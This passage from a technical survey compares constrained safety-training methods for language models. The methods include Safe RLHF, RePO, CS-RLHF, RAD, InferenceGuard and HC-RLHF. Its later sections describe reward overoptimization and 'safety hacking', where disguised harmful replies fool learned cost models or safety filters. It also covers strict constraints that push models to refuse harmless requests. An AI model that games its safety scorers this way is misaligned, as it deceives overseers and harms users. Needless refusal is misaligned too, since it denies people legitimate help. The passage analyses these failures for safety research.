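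The researchers fit a safety score to these rankings, using simple true-or-false features of each reply, and add it to a reward model trained only for helpfulness. The sum is the reward for reinforcement learning. They then evaluate this combined reward and may refit the score in a different way. This is a weighted sum that developers adjust by hand, as Ramirez and colleagues describe, but much of the adjustment happens before any policy training.

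Choosing a weight to match a ranking of replies can give quite different results from choosing it to meet a cost limit. In the three-reply example, suppose the developer wants the combined score to rank the safe answer first, the refusal second and the harmful answer last. Any $\lambda$ between 0.75 and 1 gives this order. The weight that brings average cost to zero is 0.61, which ranks the harmful answer first. The difference grows as training pushes harder toward high scores. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy with $\lambda = 0.9$ gives the harmful answer less than 0.1% of the time, while the best policy with average cost limited to zero gives it 34% of the time.

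*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a newer OpenAI method that judges the model's output instead of guessing the user's intent. The reward penalizes unsafe replies in proportion to their severity, which Safe RLHF's labels don't capture. It also credits direct help and indirect help, such as pointing the user to a safe alternative. A partial answer that leaves out the dangerous details can now earn a good reward, whereas earlier training pushed the model either to comply fully or to refuse.

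OpenAI used this method for GPT-5 and compared the model with the earlier o3, which had been trained to refuse. GPT-5 was safer on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses, its remaining failures were less severe, and it was substantially more helpful. The two models differ in much more than their safety training, so OpenAI's controlled experiments, which also favoured the new method, are better evidence. However, those experiments compare the method with refusal training, not with a limit on cost.

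## Average, per-response and high-confidence safety constraints

Safe RLHF's limit on average cost began as a stricter requirement. Dai and colleagues first wrote the problem as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(y,x)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(y,x) \le 0 \;\text{ for every prompt } x \text{ and every reply } y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x).$$

A per-response constraint requires every reply the model might give to have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues settled for limiting the average cost to at most $-d$. They describe $d$ as a way to control the probability of harmful replies, but the control is indirect because that probability also depends on how much the costs vary. If costs follow a bell curve around an average of −3, about 16% of replies are harmful when the standard deviation is 3, and about 43% when it is 16.

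### Safety compensation

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, use the term "safety compensation" for the problem that very safe replies can offset harmful ones under an average constraint. In their example, the model's reply to one prompt has a cost of −10 and its reply to another has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the second reply is harmful.

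Because Safe RLHF constrains the average cost, its Lagrange multiplier falls once that average is under the limit, so it does little to correct any replies that are still harmful.

To test this, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on three sets of prompts. Before fine-tuning, its average cost was above the limit on the first set, close to it on the second and below it on the third, although nearly half of its replies to the third set were unsafe. They ran each experiment with five random seeds and counted the unsafe replies in every training batch of 128. In the last steps of training, about a third of the replies in each batch were unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with a few under their method.

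Researchers have proposed several stronger constraints. The table shows their formulas and the result of applying each to the two-prompt example. $Q_C(q)$ is the quantile function, the cost that a share $q$ of replies do not exceed.

| Constraint | Formula | Costs of −10 and 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected cost | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le 0$ | Met |
| Per-response | $C(y,x) \le 0$ for every reply | Broken |
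| Tail (CVaR) | $\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 Q_C(q)\,dq \le 0$ | Broken for any tail smaller than the worst 75% |
| High-confidence | $\Pr\big(\mathbb{E}[C] \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta$ | Met, given enough data |
| Distributional dominance | $Q_{C_\pi}(q) \le Q_{C_{\mathrm{ref}}}(q)$ for every $q$ | Depends on the reference model |
| Almost-sure | $\sum_t \gamma^t c_t \le d$ with probability 1, every $c_t \ge 0$ | Broken if the budget $d$ is below 5 |

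### Counting only the positive costs

Peng and colleagues' method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces every negative cost with zero before averaging. Writing $\{C\}^+$ for the larger of $C$ and zero, the problem becomes

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; -\mathbb{E}[R] + \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\{C\}^+\big].$$

In the two-prompt example, the costs become 0 and 5 and average 2.5, so the harmful reply is now penalized no matter how safe the other reply is. The average of $\{C\}^+$ is zero only if no reply has a positive cost, so the new problem is equivalent to the per-response one.

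Training follows Safe RLHF's loop with three changes.

1. The algorithm sorts the replies in each batch into safe ones, with costs of zero or less, and unsafe ones.
2. For safe replies it uses only the reward advantage. For unsafe replies it uses the combined objective, reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, divided by $1+\lambda$.
3. It raises $\lambda$ by a step size times the batch average of $\{C\}^+$, up to a fixed cap.

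The sorting is necessary because the algorithm cannot cut off the cost advantage at zero. An advantage compares a reply with the critic's prediction, so a harmful reply can have a negative cost advantage if the critic predicted a higher cost.

The third step also means that $\lambda$ never falls. Alpaca-7B's average cost on the test prompts was 6.24 before training. If the excess stayed that large, the step size of 0.1 that Peng and colleagues used for this model would raise $\lambda$ from its starting value of 1 to its cap of 15 in about 23 steps. The excess shrinks as the model improves, but the penalty is probably still heavy and nearly constant for much of RePO's training.

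The next table shows results for two starting models, with safety-trained models from SACPO, the stepwise method described above, as a second comparison. The first three result columns come from the reward and cost models used in RePO's training, applied to prompts from Safe RLHF's test data. For the last column, GPT-4o judged replies to 100 of those prompts and to a separate set of dangerous or controversial requests.

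| Model | Change in reward | Average cost | Cost of zero or less | Safe according to GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca-7B, before | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
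| SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

In the Safe RLHF version of Llama, low-cost replies compensated for high-cost ones. The average cost was −6.92, far inside the limit, but 23% of replies scored above zero. RePO did better on both starting models, and the two methods ranked in the same order under GPT-4o's evaluation as under the cost model. RePO's model was not safe on every prompt under either evaluation, so it approaches the per-response constraint but does not meet it.

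Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the cut-off alone, but the models differed in other ways. For Alpaca-7B, they used Dai and colleagues' published Safe RLHF model. For Llama, they trained both models themselves, but gave RePO a learning rate 2.5 times as high and multiplied its reward term by 0.05, which made cost count 20 times as heavily relative to reward before $\lambda$ was applied. They list no such scaling for Safe RLHF. Some of RePO's advantage may therefore come from penalizing harm more heavily rather than from the cut-off.

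### Why no finite multiplier is enough

The average of $\{C\}^+$ cannot be negative, so no policy can be strictly below a limit of zero. The usual Lagrangian theory, and the methods that find $\lambda$ before training, require that some policy be strictly below the limit. Chittepu and colleagues restrict their LARA method's search for $\lambda$ to a bounded interval, partly because the best $\lambda$ may not be finite.

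With only positive costs counted, it never is, as long as the reference model can give a harmful reply at all. The closed-form policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by an exponential, which can be tiny but not zero. In the three-reply example, where a refusal, a safe answer and a harmful answer compete, the harmful answer's share becomes

$$\frac{e^{3-2\lambda}}{1 + e + e^{3-2\lambda}}.$$

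Reducing the harmful answer's share to 1% requires a $\lambda$ of about 3.1, and reducing it to 0.1% requires about 4.3. Each further tenfold reduction adds another 1.15. $\lambda$ has to be this large because of the divergence penalty. Without the penalty, any $\lambda$ above 1 would remove the harmful answer completely, because the safe answer would have the higher score.

A finite cap on $\lambda$ can be enough to suppress a clearly harmful reply. At RePO's cap of 15, the harmful answer in the example would appear less than once in a billion replies. Because the penalty is proportional to the cost, the same cap suppresses a barely harmful reply much less. If the harmful answer had the same reward of 3 but a cost of only 0.1, the policy would still give it 55% of the time.

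### What happens to harmless requests

In the ideal problem, the cut-off should make a model refuse less. Under an average limit, negative costs offset the positive costs of harmful replies, so a refusal with a cost of −2 helps the policy meet the limit more than a safe answer with a cost of −1. The cut-off sets both costs to zero, so the policy favors the more helpful reply. In the example, a policy that gives the harmful answer 1% of the time refuses 68% of the time under the average limit and 27% of the time when only positive costs count. RePO's higher reward scores in the table fit this prediction.

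The prediction assumes that the cost model correctly identifies safe replies. Suppose a novelist asks about locks and the helpful, harmless answer has a reward of 3, but the cost model wrongly gives it a cost of 0.8, as Safe RLHF's cost model did with the lock-picking reply described earlier. Under the average limit, with $\lambda = 0.61$, the answer has a combined score of 2.5 and a refusal 1.2, so the model still tends to answer. Under RePO, with $\lambda = 15$, the answer scores −9 and the refusal zero, so the model practically always refuses. Compensation allows harmful replies, but it also allows harmless replies that the cost model misjudges, which a per-response constraint comes close to banning.

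Peng and colleagues did not measure whether their models still answer harmless questions that sound dangerous. Their extra test sets consist of unsafe instructions about physical safety, requests for hateful speech, controversial topics and malicious instructions. GPT-4o was also instructed to prioritize harmlessness when it compared two models' replies. One warning sign is that RePO's models ended with average costs well below zero, and lower than Safe RLHF's, even though RePO gives no credit for costs below zero.

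The closest evidence comes from SafeDPO, which also aims to make every reply safe and refused more of the harmless XSTest prompts than Safe RLHF did. SafeDPO is a different algorithm with no cost model, so this result doesn't carry over to RePO, but it is a good reason to run XSTest on RePO.

### A fixed penalty on the average

Pandit and colleagues also use a cut-off in Certifiable Safe RLHF (CS-RLHF), the method that their classifier belongs to. They drop the changing multiplier and maximize

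$$J_R(\theta) - \lambda \max\big(J_C(\theta),\, 0\big), \qquad J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] - d,$$

with $\lambda$ fixed. The formula resembles RePO's, but the cut-off applies after averaging and not before. In the two-prompt example, with a limit of zero, the average is −2.5, the cut-off turns it into zero, and there is no penalty at all. RePO's penalty on the same two replies is $2.5\lambda$.

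CS-RLHF therefore still lets safe replies compensate for unsafe ones, since its penalty applies at full strength when the average cost is over the limit and vanishes when it is under. Pandit and colleagues write that their objective enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)" because constraining the worst possible reply would make optimization brittle. This is in tension with their criticism of Lagrangian methods, which they make partly on the grounds that resisting jailbreaks requires guarantees for each individual case.

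Their cost model helps more than their penalty does. It is a classifier that gives a probability of harm between 0 and 1, so even a very safe reply can never score −10. With $d = 0.1$, a reply with a cost of zero is only 0.1 below the limit, while a certainly harmful one is 0.9 above it. If the average cost is under the limit, at most 20% of replies can have a harm probability of one half or more. The same bound would hold if Safe RLHF's changing multiplier enforced the limit on this classifier.

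The guarantee in the method's name comes from a theorem. Let every reward lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. If

$$\lambda \ge \frac{R_{\max}}{\epsilon},$$

then the policy that maximizes the penalized objective earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit, and its average cost exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$. The proof of the second part is by contradiction. A policy that exceeded the limit by more than $\epsilon$ would lose more than $\lambda\epsilon \ge R_{\max}$ to the penalty, leaving it with a negative total. The best policy within the limit pays no penalty, and Pandit and colleagues take its total to be at least zero, so the first policy could not have been the maximum.

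The last step fails if the best policy within the limit has a negative average reward, which the theorem's assumption allows. Suppose $R_{\max} = 1$, the only policy within the limit has a reward of −1, and a second policy has a reward of 1 but exceeds the limit by $1.5\epsilon$. With $\lambda = 1/\epsilon$, the second policy's total is −0.5, which is higher than the first policy's −1, so the policy that maximizes the total breaks the promised bound. Doubling the required $\lambda$ to $2R_{\max}/\epsilon$ repairs the proof.

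The larger difficulty is that the theorem requires a heavy penalty, but Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate $\lambda$ by trial, without using $R_{\max}$. In one setting, they fixed $\lambda$ at 30. If rewards ran up to 10, the theorem would then allow the average probability of harm to exceed the limit by about 33 percentage points. The theorem also leaves out the divergence penalty they add in training, and it describes the exact maximum of the objective, which a training run may not find.

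CS-RLHF still performed well. Human judges found its replies less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 677 of 1,172 prompts and more harmful on 455, with 40 ties. It did not seem to refuse more often. On XSTest, human judges approved its replies to 225 of the 250 harmless prompts and 191 of the 200 dangerous ones, compared with 221 and 179 for Safe RLHF. But CS-RLHF changes both the classifier and the penalty, and Pandit and colleagues leave it to future work to separate their effects. In the experiment described earlier, the classifier alone produced a clear gain within Safe RLHF's ordinary training.

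### Limits on the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures the tail of the cost distribution by averaging the cost over the worst share of cases. The parameter $\alpha$ sets that share. With $\alpha = 0$, CVaR is the ordinary average, with $\alpha = 0.9$ it averages the worst 10%, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 it approaches the cost of the worst reply. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes *risk-averse* versions of RLHF, which apply the same idea to the reward by maximizing average performance over the worst share of responses instead of over all of them.

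A convenient way to compute CVaR is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{t}\Big\{\, t + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\{C - t\}^+\big] \Big\},$$

which resembles RePO's cut-off with a movable threshold $t$. Because $t$ can be negative, a limit of zero on CVaR leaves slack. In the three-reply example, a model that always refuses has a CVaR of −2, so a finite $\lambda$ can satisfy the constraint exactly.

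A CVaR constraint still lets safe replies offset harmful ones within the tail. If the CVaR of the worst 10% is at most zero, no more than 10% of replies can be harmful. In the example, 3.3% are harmful, and the safe replies in the rest of the worst 10% offset them. Bringing the harmful share down to 1% would require limiting the CVaR of the worst 3%. Still, $\alpha$ gives developers a maximum share of harmful replies, which a limit on the average doesn't.

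Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, try to constrain the whole distribution of costs. In their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), the trained policy should have a lower cost than the reference model at every quantile: its best replies should be safer than the reference model's best, its typical replies safer than the typical ones and its worst safer than the worst. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. Enforcing it directly is difficult, so RAD uses the constraint

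$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big\{Q_{C_{\mathrm{ref}}}(q) - Q_{C_\pi}(q)\big\}^+\, dq \;\ge\; \kappa,$$

where $w(q)$ says how much each quantile matters. Equal weights correspond to the average. Putting all the weight on the top tenth corresponds to CVaR, and other choices raise the weight gradually toward the worst cases.

This substitute adds up the quantiles where the policy improved and ignores those where it got worse. Suppose the reference model's replies to two prompts both have a cost of 0, and the trained model's replies have costs of −25 and 5. With equal weights, the improvement is 12.5, which satisfies the $\kappa$ of 10 that the researchers used, although the second reply became harmful. Ignoring the quantiles that got worse therefore lets improvement in one reply compensate for harm in another again. With the weight on the top tenth of costs, the constraint would reject this model. Chittepu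 and colleagues prove that meeting the constraint lowers the chosen measure of risk by $\kappa$ only if no quantile gets worse. They say such reversals typically shrink toward zero near the end of training.

Qwen2.5-3B was trained using RAD with seven weightings and three random seeds each, and the cost model was used to judge safety. Safe RLHF, with a comparable limit, gave safe replies 93% of the time. RAD with equal weights did so 92% of the time, so constraining the whole distribution did not improve safety by itself. The CVaR version reached 97%, and the three weightings that rise most steeply toward the worst cases reached 96%. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in its worst tenth of replies, as intended. When replies from the two were compared, the CVaR version's more often had the lower reward.

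On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini rated the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts and more harmful on 24.9%, a gap smaller than the variation between seeds. The version with exponentially rising weights did better and was rated less harmful on 28.0% of prompts and more harmful on 19.9%. These differences are modest, and the Safe RLHF models were also trained with a different algorithm, which uses critics while RAD does not.

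### Limits that hold while the model writes

An almost-sure constraint must hold with probability 1, which for practical purposes means on every reply. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, pursue it without retraining the language model. Their method, InferenceGuard, adapts the safety budget of *Saute RL* to text. Each token can carry a safety cost, and the model starts every reply with a budget $z_0 = d$. After each token the budget becomes

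$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}.$$

If the remaining safety budget reaches zero, the reply receives a very large penalty, infinite in the theory. Costs in this scheme are never negative, so a safe passage cannot restore budget that a harmful one has used, and a safe reply to one user cannot offset a harmful reply to another. The remaining budget is part of the state, so a single policy can become more careful as the budget runs down, with no multiplier to tune.

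Ji and colleagues prove that if the best policy for this penalized problem has a finite expected penalty, it stays within the budget with probability 1. A finite expected penalty requires that the model can finish a reply to any prompt without exhausting the budget, for example by refusing. The proof also requires that costs are never negative. The Safe RLHF cost model used in the experiments gives safe text negative scores, so the proof covers it only if those scores are removed first.

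The working system approximates the best policy by search. It samples several continuations of the reply, keeps the best few and repeats, while a small critic network predicts whether the reply will stay within the budget. On the *PKU-SafeRLHF* test prompts with a budget of 10, it kept 91.04% of Alpaca-7B's replies within the budget, and 100% of those from Beaver-v3, which had already been trained for safety with Safe RLHF. The guarantee for the ideal policy clearly doesn't transfer to the search, since nearly one in eleven of Alpaca-7B's replies exceeded a budget that no reply should exceed. The tests did not cover jailbreaks.

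The comparisons are still informative about compensation. Ji and colleagues added a cost term with a fixed multiplier to several existing methods of steering output. Some of these had a reasonable average cost, but none met the limit, and they were needlessly cautious with replies that were already safe.

Pandit and colleagues offer a simpler option for best-of-N. The system picks among finished replies and has no average to constrain, so they apply the cut-off to each candidate. Each one is scored by its reward minus $\lambda \max(c - d, 0)$, where $c$ is its cost and $d$ is the limit. If at least one candidate is safe and $\lambda$ is large enough, the chosen reply's cost exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$. With ten candidates, more than 90% of replies were safe, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF. This method gives the per-response protection that their training objective lacks, but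 it requires generating ten replies for each one sent.

### A test before release

The constraints so far change what a model must achieve. A high-confidence constraint keeps the average but asks for evidence that the finished model meets it. Chittepu and colleagues build HC-RLHF on this idea, borrowing from a family of "Seldonian" algorithms, which let the user set the highest acceptable probability $\delta$ of returning an unsafe solution. The requirement is

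$$\Pr\big(\mathbb{E}[C] \le \tau\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $\tau$ is the limit and the probability is over the random data that the algorithm receives.

HC-RLHF first sets aside some prompts for a final test. It then trains a candidate model on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic limit,

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[C] + K(\delta)\,\hat{\mathbb{S}}[C] \le \tau,$$

where $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ and $\hat{\mathbb{S}}$ are the average and standard deviation of cost in a sample. The margin makes it likelier that the model passes the test later. By their formula, $K$ is about 0.5 for batches of 128 replies, 4,000 test prompts and $\delta = 0.1$. That is a large margin: with a standard deviation of 16, the average must fall 8 points below the limit.

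The margin is meant to allow for sampling error, but it also limits compensation because it grows with the spread of costs. In the two-prompt example, the standard deviation is 7.5, so the pessimistic cost is $-2.5 + 0.5 \times 7.5 = 1.25$, and the model fails the constraint. The protection is partial, because if costs followed a bell curve, a model exactly at the pessimistic limit of zero would still give harmful replies 31% of the time.

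The final test uses the reserved prompts. The candidate answers each one, the cost model scores the replies, and Student's t-test gives an upper bound on the true average:

$$U = \bar{C} + \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}\; t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}.$$

Here $\bar{C}$ is the average cost of the $m$ test replies, $s$ is their standard deviation, and $t$ is a number from standard tables, about 1.28 for a large sample and $\delta = 0.1$. HC-RLHF releases the model if $U$ is at or below $\tau$ and otherwise returns "No Solution Found". It can release an unsafe model only if $U$ is below the model's true average cost, which happens with probability at most $\delta$ under the t-test.

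Chittepu and colleagues ran the procedure 30 times with the small model Qwen2-1.5B, a limit of zero and $\delta = 0.1$, drawing 1,000 training examples each time. None of the resulting models was unsafe when checked on a large separate dataset. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 successes in a row would happen only about 4% of the time, so the result supports the guarantee. Because every candidate passed the final test, the experiment shows that pessimistic training produces models well within the limit, but gives little evidence about whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

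A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on a version of Llama 3.2 at five limits.

| Limit on average cost | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe RLHF | met | met | met | missed | missed |
| HC-RLHF | met | met | met | met | met |

Chittepu and colleagues ran only one trial at each limit, which they acknowledge is too few to estimate a failure rate. Safe RLHF also targets the limit itself, so small violations are unsurprising, and a developer could allow for them by setting a stricter limit than necessary. HC-RLHF's extra strictness didn't seem to reduce helpfulness. GPT-4o-mini preferred HC-RLHF's replies for helpfulness on 55 of 100 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 30, though HC-RLHF used a different training algorithm from standard Safe RLHF.

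The proof relies only on the final test, so a developer could apply the same test to a model from Safe RLHF, RePO or any other method and get the same guarantee. But the guarantee covers only one attempt. If a developer trained ten unsafe models, and each had the maximum 10% chance of passing a fresh test, there would be a 65% chance that at least one passed. Reusing the same test prompts after a failure would weaken the guarantee further, because the developer would be selecting models that happen to do well on those prompts.

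A pass on the t-test assumes that the average of the test costs is nearly normally distributed. This is reasonable for thousands of ordinary scores but less so if a few replies have very large costs, since a sample may contain none of them. Hoeffding's inequality, which Chittepu and colleagues offer as an alternative, doesn't need this assumption but requires known bounds on the costs. It is also more cautious. For costs between −50 and 50 and 4,000 prompts, its margin is 1.7, compared with about 0.3 for the t-test when the standard deviation is 16.

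The guarantee also holds only if the prompts keep coming from the same source. Chittepu and colleagues note that users may rephrase requests to evade detection and that rare harmful prompts may become common, and they leave both problems to future work. "No Solution Found" counts as safe by definition, but if a developer then falls back on the base model, as they suggest one might, the guarantee does not cover that model.

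The test also assumes that the cost model's scores are correct. A policy trained against those scores may have learned to produce replies that the cost model scores too low, and more test prompts would not expose the error because the same cost model grades the final test. Even with perfect scores, the guarantee covers only the average cost. A model with an average cost of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 16 would probably pass the test at a limit of zero with 4,000 prompts, yet nearly half of its replies would be harmful if its costs were normally distributed.

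## Whether the constraint holds under optimization pressure

A developer who reports that a language model meets its cost limit could mean that the learned cost is under the limit on the training prompts, that it is also under the limit on new prompts, or that the replies are actually safe. These claims need different evidence, and most constrained methods address only the first.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Methods that address it |
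| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned cost is under the limit on training prompts | The cost model's scores during training | Safe RLHF, one-shot dualization, constrained DPO, RePO, CS-RLHF, RAD |
| Learned cost is under the limit on new prompts | The cost model's scores on prompts kept out of training | HC-RLHF, for prompts from the same source; InferenceGuard, which checks each reply as the model writes it |
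| Replies are safe | Judgements from people, or from a judge that makes different mistakes | None guarantees it |

SACPO and SafeDPO do not constrain a learned cost, but they still learn from a finite set of human judgements, which may be a poor guide to replies that nobody labelled.

Evidence of actual safety comes from separate evaluations, such as one in which crowdworkers flagged 2.45% of the final Safe RLHF model's replies. These evaluations sometimes disagree sharply with the cost model. For Alpaca-7B trained with RePO, GPT-4o rated a share of replies safe that was 24 percentage points lower than the cost model's, though GPT-4o saw a partly different set of prompts.

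### Overoptimization

Learned scores and actual quality tend to diverge as training continues. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Having people judge every version of a policy would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of those labels. They then optimized policies against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

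The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let $u$ be the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting model. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(u) = u\,(a - b\,u), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(u) = u\,(a - b \ln u),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, for instance, the gold score under best-of-$n$ peaks at $u = 2$ and is back at its starting value at $u = 4$. The divergence of best-of-$n$ is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so the peak comes at about 150 draws and the return to the start at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and then confirmed its predictions up to 60,000.

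Larger proxy reward models and more labels reduced overoptimization. A larger policy gained less from the training but overoptimized by about the same amount. The experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, but the pattern also appears in other models and without reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same formula fits DPO-style training when GPT-4's preferences are the measure of quality. Constrained versions of DPO therefore don't avoid overoptimization just because they have no reward model.

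Purely random errors would not make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher proxy score still means higher quality on average, though quality rises less than the score does. If quality and noise have equal variance, two extra proxy points mean one extra point of quality on average. Since the gold score did fall, the errors must follow some other pattern. They might be largest among the replies with the highest scores.

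### How a cost model differs

Training lowers the predicted cost, so the dangerous errors are harmful replies that the cost model scores as safe. Scoring safe replies as harmful makes the language model less helpful but no more harmful. Ordinary RLHF always rewards a higher score, whereas Safe RLHF's multiplier $\lambda$ falls once the average cost is under the limit, which weakens the pressure to lower it further. This should make a cost model harder to overoptimize than a reward model.

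However, while $\lambda$ is above zero, training favours a low learned cost whether or not the score is right. For example, a disguised version of the harmful answer in the earlier example could have the same content and the same reward of 3, but wording that leads the cost model to score it −1 instead of 2. In the closed-form solution, the constraint multiplies the odds of the disguised version relative to the original by $e^{3\lambda/\beta}$, which is about 20 when $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are both 1.

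When the cost limit is slack, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the reward alone determines which undetected harms become more common. The reward in Safe RLHF favors these harms because crowdworkers ranked helpfulness without regard to harm. A full answer to a dangerous question therefore tends to earn more reward than a cautious one.

Suppose the reference model gives the disguised answer 1% of the time and each of the other three replies 33% of the time. Suppose also that the constraint removes every reply with a learned cost above zero. The table shows the ideal policy as the divergence penalty $\beta$ gets weaker, which allows harder optimization for reward.

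| Divergence penalty $\beta$ | Refusal | Safe answer | Disguised harmful answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No optimization | 49% | 49% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 23% | 63% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 36% | 59% |
| 0.25 | 0.02% | 1% | 99% |

No reply in the table has a positive learned cost, so every row satisfies even the per-response constraint. Safe RLHF's penalty of 0.1 is weaker than any in the table, but its scores are on a different scale, and real training stops long before it reaches the ideal policy.

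### The theory of safety hacking

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses a system that draws $N$ replies, discards those that a learned safety model rejects, and returns the remaining reply with the highest learned reward. Safety hacking occurs when the returned reply passes the safety model but is unsafe. If no reply passes, the system returns nothing, which doesn't count as safety hacking.

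The failure begins when the safety model lets some unsafe replies through (contamination). If the reward model ranks those replies above the safe ones, the system returns them more often than it would by choosing at random (amplification).

For any reward level $t$, let $\Psi_A(t)$ be the probability that a single draw is safe, passes the safety model and scores above $t$. Let $\Psi_B(t)$ be the same probability for an unsafe reply. The system is certain to return an unsafe reply if at least one passing unsafe reply scores above $t$ and no passing safe reply does. This gives the bound

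$$\Pr(\text{safety hacking}) \;\ge\; \big(1-\Psi_A(t)\big)^N - \big(1-\Psi_A(t)-\Psi_B(t)\big)^N.$$

Suppose 1% of draws are unsafe replies that pass the safety model and score higher than any safe reply can. Then $\Psi_A$ is zero at that level, and the bound becomes $1 - 0.99^N$. The system fails at least 63% of the time with 100 draws and 99% with 500.

This 1% is a demanding condition, because an unsafe reply has to pass the check and also outscore every possible safe reply. If one draw in a thousand is a safe reply that clears the same reward level, the bound is 57% with 100 draws. It peaks at about 72% near 240 draws, then falls because a high-scoring safe reply also becomes likely. With more draws, the outcome depends on whether safe or unsafe replies become rare faster as reward increases. Wachi and colleagues prove that if the unsafe replies have the heavier upper tail, meaning the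 safe ones become rare faster, the probability of safety hacking approaches 1 as $N$ grows.

Low average error in the safety and reward models gives little protection against safety hacking. Wachi and colleagues construct a case in which a fraction $\varepsilon$ of draws are unsafe replies that pass, and both models' average errors are proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. About $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ draws are still enough to cause safety hacking with probability $1-\delta$. If one reply in a thousand is unsafe and passes, 3,000 draws lead to a failure 95% of the time. The result also extends to mixtures of prompts. If unsafe replies have the heavier tail on 5% of prompts, the overall failure rate eventually reaches at least 5%, however well the system does on the rest.

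### Experiments with best-of-N

Wachi and colleagues first ran a simulation. Each sampled reply had a 39% chance of being safe and passing the filter, a 1% chance of being unsafe and passing, and a 60% chance of being correctly rejected. The unsafe replies had a true reward of 0.2, compared with 0.8 for the safe ones, but the errors in their learned reward were five times as wide. As $N$ rose from 1 to 8,192, the rate of safety hacking rose from 0.023 to 0.9996, and the average true reward of the returned reply fell from about 0.786 to 0.200.

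The spread of the errors explains the reversal. A safe reply needs an error of five standard deviations to score above 1.8, while an unsafe one needs an error of only 1.6 standard deviations. Among 8,192 draws, about 4.5 unsafe replies should score above 1.8, compared with about 0.001 safe ones. When the system chose at random among the replies that passed, it chose unsafe replies at a rate close to their share of that group.

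In the second experiment, the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 replies to each of 714 test prompts from JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench, three collections of harmful requests. Llama Guard 3, a public safety classifier, filtered the replies, and the first-round reward model from Safe RLHF ranked those that passed. HarmBench's classifier determined which replies counted as unsafe.

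| At $N = 256$ | Safe RLHF's reward model | Skywork reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety hacking, total | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| No safe reply passed the filter | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| An unsafe reply outscored the safe ones | 11.7% | 5.3% |

With a single draw, the rate was 9.1%. With more draws, it rose when Safe RLHF's reward model ranked the replies and fell when Skywork-Reward-V2, another public model, ranked them. Both cases used the same replies, filter and safety labels, so only the ranking can explain the difference. Under Safe RLHF's reward model, GPT-5-mini also scored the returned replies lower as $N$ grew, using a rubric that penalized unsafe and unresponsive answers.

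Wachi and colleagues don't establish why the two reward models differ. One plausible explanation is that a reward model trained on rankings that ignored harm gets little training signal to score unsafe replies lower. If so, separating harm from helpfulness, which made people's judgements more consistent, may also increase the reward for undetected harm.

These experiments are limited evidence about constrained training. Best-of-N selects among a fixed model's replies, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model. Drawing 256 replies corresponds to a divergence of about 4.5, but Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-N for the same effect, so the results don't translate directly. The prompts were all adversarial, so 13.4% is not an estimate of how often an ordinary user would see an unsafe reply. HarmBench's classifier also makes mistakes,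 and Wachi and colleagues don't treat its verdicts as ground truth. The rise under Safe RLHF's reward model was only about four percentage points over 256 draws, far smaller than the theory's worst case.

### Training against a safety judge

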